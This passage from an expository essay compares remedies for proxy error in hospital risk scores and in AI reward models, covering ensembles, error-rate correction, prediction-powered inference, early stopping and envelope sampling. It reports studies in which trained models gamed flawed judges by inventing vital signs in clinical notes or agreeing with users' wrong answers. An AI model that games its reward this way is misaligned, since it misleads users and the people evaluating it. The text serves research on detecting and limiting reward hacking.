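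Kasy proposes looking instead at how a decision changes the welfare of the people it affects, with more weight on those who are worse off. A defender of the shared account can accept this by making welfare the true target. Profit then becomes a proxy with a large error, and the passed-over employees are among the people rated too low. The equation works equally well whether V is profit or welfare, so the company and its employees can't use it to settle which one to choose.

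## Do remedies from one field work in the other?

Once people agree on a true target V, they can try to limit the damage from a bad proxy U. The hospital could replace its cost label or drop some of the inputs. Other remedies estimate the proxy error e or limit how far a system can exploit it. Statisticians designed most of the estimation methods for fixed data, whereas AI researchers designed most of the limits for policies that change during training. A remedy from one field can therefore fail in the other even when its mathematics still applies.

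### Several flawed measurements instead of one

A hospital that distrusts medical bills as a measure of health can combine them with other measurements. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, treat health as a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which affects things that can be measured. They used eight measurements from the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, including blood pressure, the severity of diabetes, the number of chronic conditions and total cost. Their model infers health from what the eight have in common, and predicts it from the previous year's records. For each prediction, it treats the patient as Black, so two patients who differ only in race get the same score.

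| Score | How many fewer chronic conditions white patients had than Black patients with the same score |
|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.96 |
| Predicted cost, adjusted for race | 0.58 |
| Predicted latent health | 0.05 |

The last gap is small enough to be due to chance. But the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight measurements, so this comparison partly tests the model against data used to build it. It is also one of the measurements that differed most by race among people with the same estimated health. There may therefore still be a gap in health itself even when the gap in chronic conditions is near zero.

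The method assumes that, among equally healthy people, the measurements are unrelated. If they instead share an error c, each measurement is V + c + noise, and combining many of them removes the noise but leaves V + c. People who rarely see a doctor have low bills and few diagnoses, so c is negative for them, and more measurements of the same kind won't reveal it.

AI developers use a similar remedy called an ensemble. They train several reward models and use the average or lowest score. This helps when the models disagree about an answer, as they may if it is unlike their training data. But ten reward models trained on ratings from people who like flattery will all learn to reward flattery. An ensemble can reduce the reward models' mistakes about human verdicts (U − H), but not the mistakes in the verdicts themselves (H − V). The title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), which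 Dandapanthula and colleagues cite, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Using the lowest score would be a poor choice for a hospital, because it guards against overrating and the hospital's main problem was underrating. Suppose three models score one patient's illness at 5, 5 and 5, and another's at 8, 6 and 3. The second patient has the higher average but the lower minimum, and so would lose the place to the first. Models are likely to disagree most about people with few medical records, who often have poor access to care.

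An analyst can also model how the error arises. Mikhaeil and colleagues built such a model for diabetes from published rates of undiagnosed disease. In it, a doctor diagnoses the disease once its severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. The model predicted diabetes better than ordinary regressions, whether or not the regressions included insurance status.

The approach also did almost as well on simulated crime data as a model trained on people's true behaviour. But its starting assumptions were centred on the true values, which nobody would know in practice. When it was given a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, its errors again depended on neighbourhood.

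A reward model could have a similar threshold if raters hold blunt answers to a higher standard than flattering ones. The developer would need expert grades to measure how much higher that standard is, because the ratings alone can't separate a taste for flattery from a real difference in quality.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an analyst knows how often a yes-or-no label is wrong, the training procedure can allow for it. As before, p is the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1, and q the chance of the reverse. Let L₁ be the penalty that a prediction would deserve if the truth were 1, and L₀ the penalty if it were 0. The method that Guerdan and colleagues use for risk scores replaces these with

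label 1: [(1 − p)L₁ − qL₀] / (1 − p − q)

label 0: [(1 − q)L₀ − pL₁] / (1 − p − q).

When the truth is 1, the label is 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q. Averaging the two penalties with those weights gives L₁, and the same calculation works for L₀. The method uses separate error rates for treated and untreated people, and it also weights people differently to account for past decisions about whom to treat.

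The researchers tested it on simulated data in which they knew the truth. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for untreated people.

| Error rates | Ignoring the errors | Correcting with estimated rates | Correcting with the true rates | Training on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 40% | 51 | 69 | 74 | 77 |
| p = 20%, q = 20% | 75 | 67 | 73 | 77 |
| p = 40%, q = 0 | 62 | 65 | 75 | 77 |

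When the two kinds of error were equally common, ignoring them worked better than correcting them. Such errors don't move the best cut-off for a yes-or-no decision, so correcting them helps little and can add noise.

This version of the method assumes that, for a given treatment, the error rates are the same for everyone. The error in the hospital's label depends on race, so the hospital would need separate rates for each racial group. A developer would need separate rates for each policy, since Fiedler found that an AI judge's error rates can differ greatly between two models' answers.

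Researchers already correct AI judges this way, often with few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs from scientific peer reviews to estimate GPT-5.4's error rates, then uses those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviews, although the larger set included such pairs. The paper calls it plausible but untested that the same error rates apply to them.

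*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how the correction can break down. The study used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge was wrong 2.3% of the time for MovieLens, a film catalogue, but 21.8% of the time for Amazon, so using one error rate for both would have been misleading. For MovieLens, the labelled sample contained only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were below zero.

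The correction is useless if the judge never flags anything, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number no matter how many failures the judge missed. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions flagged nothing in the main batch.

### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

An analyst can avoid modelling the errors by measuring their average directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. In the notation used here,

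average V = average U over all cases − average e over the cases with trusted labels.

Suppose a judge approves 78% of 10,000 answers, and experts grade a random 200 of them. Within the 200, the judge wrongly approves 24 answers and wrongly rejects 8, so it overestimates the approval rate by 16/200, or 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 70%. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 using the expert grades alone. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore improves precision about as much as adding 67 expert grades. With a more accurate judge, the improvement would be equivalent to adding far more expert grades.

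*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because both samples come from the same population. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes simulations of nine statistical tests in which the corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate despite strong judge bias, while tests on the raw scores did not. With very few trusted labels, however, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

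Landesberg and Narayan ran their experiment 50 times. The 95% confidence intervals they calculated from raw judge scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for the judge's errors contained it about 95% of the time.

A hospital could use the same method by giving blood tests to a few hundred randomly chosen patients. It would have to estimate the average error separately for each group and range of scores, because subtracting one overall average would leave the ranking unchanged.

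Training a language model also requires more than an overall average, because the policy responds to differences in e between answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) therefore uses a small set of human comparisons to correct training on a large set of AI comparisons. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to image generators. It reports the largest gains where the AI's preferences were furthest from people's, and results competitive with training only on human labels. But if all the comparisons are between answers from the starting policy, the human labels give little information about the answers a much-changed policy will produce.

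### Staying close and stopping early

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues tested, works best if the proxy was reliable under that policy. The hospital's proxy was already unfair under the policy in use, so staying close to that policy would preserve the problem. In the label experiments, switching the label from cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. If the hospital made that switch but reassigned no more than 5% of places, the share could not rise above 19.1%. A limit on change makes more sense when the change itself creates the danger, as when a lender's new score encourages applicants to manipulate their records.

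Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when training should stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every policy is a point in a space and every reward is a direction in it. At first, training moves the policy straight in the proxy reward's direction. No action can have a probability above 1 or below 0, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary. It then has to move along the boundary, where the proxy reward rises more slowly.

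Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, and training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ.

The proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate, so a developer can monitor cos φ without observing V. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate.

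In experiments on small simulated worlds, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it. But the rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true reward is further from the proxy than θ, the rule may give no protection. To choose θ, the developer therefore has to know something about V, for instance from expert grades.

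A ranking has no training path of this kind, but a hospital can reduce selection pressure by drawing patients at random from a wider group of high scorers. In the earlier example, two equal groups have the same distribution of illness, and bills understate everyone's illness in group A by 0.5 standard deviations.

| How the hospital fills places for 3% of patients | Share from group A | Average illness, in standard deviations above the mean |
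|---|---|---|
| The top 3% of scores | 24% | 2.2 |
| A lottery among the top half | 40% | 0.8 |
| The top 3%, after adding 0.5 to group A's scores | 50% | 2.3 |

The lottery makes selection fairer between the groups, but it gives many places to people who are not very ill. If the hospital can measure the error, correcting it is fairer than the lottery and gives fewer places to those people.

### Giving old comparisons new weights

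To keep a reward model accurate as the policy's answers change, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it during training without collecting new ratings. They give each old comparison a weight equal to

chance that the new policy writes both answers / chance that the old policy wrote both.

Comparisons between answers typical of the new policy then get more weight. The researchers also move the penalty's reference point to the latest policy, since the retrained reward model should be more accurate for answers like that policy's.

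The table shows how often another, larger reward model preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

| Language model | Ordinary training | Re-weighted reward model, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 percentage points.

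It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. In a separate comparison on Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, moving the reference point alone raised that to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. In the language experiments, the researchers raised the ratios to the power 0.001 to stop a few comparisons from dominating. This made the weights nearly equal, since even a ratio of a billion becomes about 1.02.

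Extreme ratios are a sign that the old data contain few answers like the new ones. Landesberg and Narayan used similar weights to estimate the quality of new policies from the reference policy's answers. Even after they stabilised the weights, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, roughly chance level. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge worked much better.

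Re-weighting came from statistics, and Guerdan and colleagues' method for risk scores already includes a version of it. Re-weighting can help a hospital whose patients have become older since it collected its data. It can't fix the cost label, because the re-weighted data still record bills, and it can't stop a reward model from learning the raters' preference for flattery.

### Choosing which cases to label

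A sample of typical answers may contain none of the rare ones that a judge badly overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask which answers experts should grade before training starts. In their method, experts grade a sample, the developers use the grades to revise the judge, and training then uses the revised judge. If k is the strength of training, as before, they prove that

regret ≤ (k/2) × C × (variance of the revised judge's error in the sampling distribution).

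Regret here also includes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. C is large if training could produce a policy that favours some answer much more than the sample did. To keep C small, *envelope sampling* considers every reward within a chosen distance of the current judge. It finds the highest probability each answer could have after training on any of those rewards, then samples answers in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, the developers first train a policy on the flawed judge, then sample from that policy with extra weight on its rarer answers.

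The test used clinical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure readings. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert doctors, and another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight graded notes.

| Policy | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
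|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised using typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second experiment, users stated a wrong answer to a trivia question and the judge rewarded the model for agreeing. Optimising the model against the judge raised its rate of agreement with the wrong answer from 3.1% to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on typical answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 envelope samples.

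The method assumes that the current judge's ratings are close enough to the truth, which developers usually can't verify. If experts would value an answer that the judge rates extremely low, a policy trained on the judge may never produce it for them to grade.

The hospital can easily apply the principle to a ranking if it is sure that the proxy never misstates anyone's illness by more than M. A patient who scores more than 2M above the cut-off must then be among the sickest, and one who scores more than 2M below it can't be, so the hospital can use all its blood tests on the patients in between. But if some people have such poor access to care that bills understate their illness by far more than M, this plan would miss the patients the proxy harms most.

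### Validating a proxy across many experiments

Medical researchers trust a surrogate endpoint more if changes in it have predicted changes in the outcome across many trials. A developer can treat training runs as trials, recording how much each run changed the average reward and the average expert grade. One run is not enough to justify trusting the reward. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any single measurement affected by a treatment can be rescaled to match the treatment's average effect on the outcome.

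Online companies have the most practice at choosing proxies, because they run many A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to use the results of past tests to combine several short-term measurements into one proxy. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) recommends keeping a library of measurements that worked in earlier experiments. It also warns that, in practice, companies can't test the assumption that these measurements capture the treatment's whole effect.

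*PROXIMA* (2026) cites an evaluation at Netflix that covered 200 tests with 1,098 versions. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time, but launch decisions based on them had a precision of 79%, so about a fifth of the recommended launches would have been mistakes by the 63-day measure. *PROXIMA* proposes scoring how reliable an existing proxy is and looking for groups of users for whom it fails, much as a fairness auditor does.

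This approach may be less reliable for training runs, because a new run can push the proxy much further than any earlier one. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula gold score = d(α − βd) to best-of-n sampling. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, and a proxy that rises in proportion to d, four mild runs at d = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would have gold scores of 0.475, 0.9, 1.275 and 1.6. A straight line fits these scores almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99, and predicts a score of about 7.6 at d = 10, where the formula gives zero. Past experiments are better evidence if they include some runs that pushed the proxy far enough for the gold score to fall.

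Developers also release few major versions, and other things, such as advertising, change at the same time. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, instead compares users of the same version, because someone who mostly writes code benefits more from better coding than someone who writes fiction. Records of what people use a model for are noisy, which shrinks the estimated effect, so Tribbia divides the estimate by a measure of the records' reliability. In simulated data with three versions of a model and a true effect of 1, this gave 0.876 / 0.861 = 1.017. Even on real data, the method would relate quality ratings to how much people use the product, and usage may be a poor proxy for how much it helps them.

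A company that sells risk scores to many hospitals could do something similar by comparing the hospitals that adopt a new score. At each hospital, it would measure how much the predicted cost of the selected patients changed and how much patients' health changed. It would need to measure both separately for each racial group, because a score could predict benefits well on average and still fail one group.

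### Measuring the error under the new policy

Every remedy that aims to improve the true target depends on how e behaves under the new policy, which is unknown. Someone has to measure V for some of the cases that policy affects, or justify an assumption about e. Correcting for known error rates assumes that those rates carry over, and re-weighting assumes that the old data contain enough cases like the new ones. Early stopping and envelope sampling assume a limit on how far the true target can be from the proxy. For fairness, the measurements or assumptions have to cover each group.

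Earlier expert grades can support such an assumption, but they can't replace a check on the new policy. The hospital also needs measurements from patients it doesn't select, because those whose illness the score understates most are unlikely to be selected. If the programme changes spending or diagnoses, the hospital needs measurements from patients inside and outside the programme.

The hospital can do part of this before the new score affects anyone, by listing the patients the score would select and examining a sample of those above and below the cut-off. But a developer has to at least partly train a policy to find out what it will write. Experts therefore have to keep grading outputs during training, and the grades from one stage may not describe the errors in the next.
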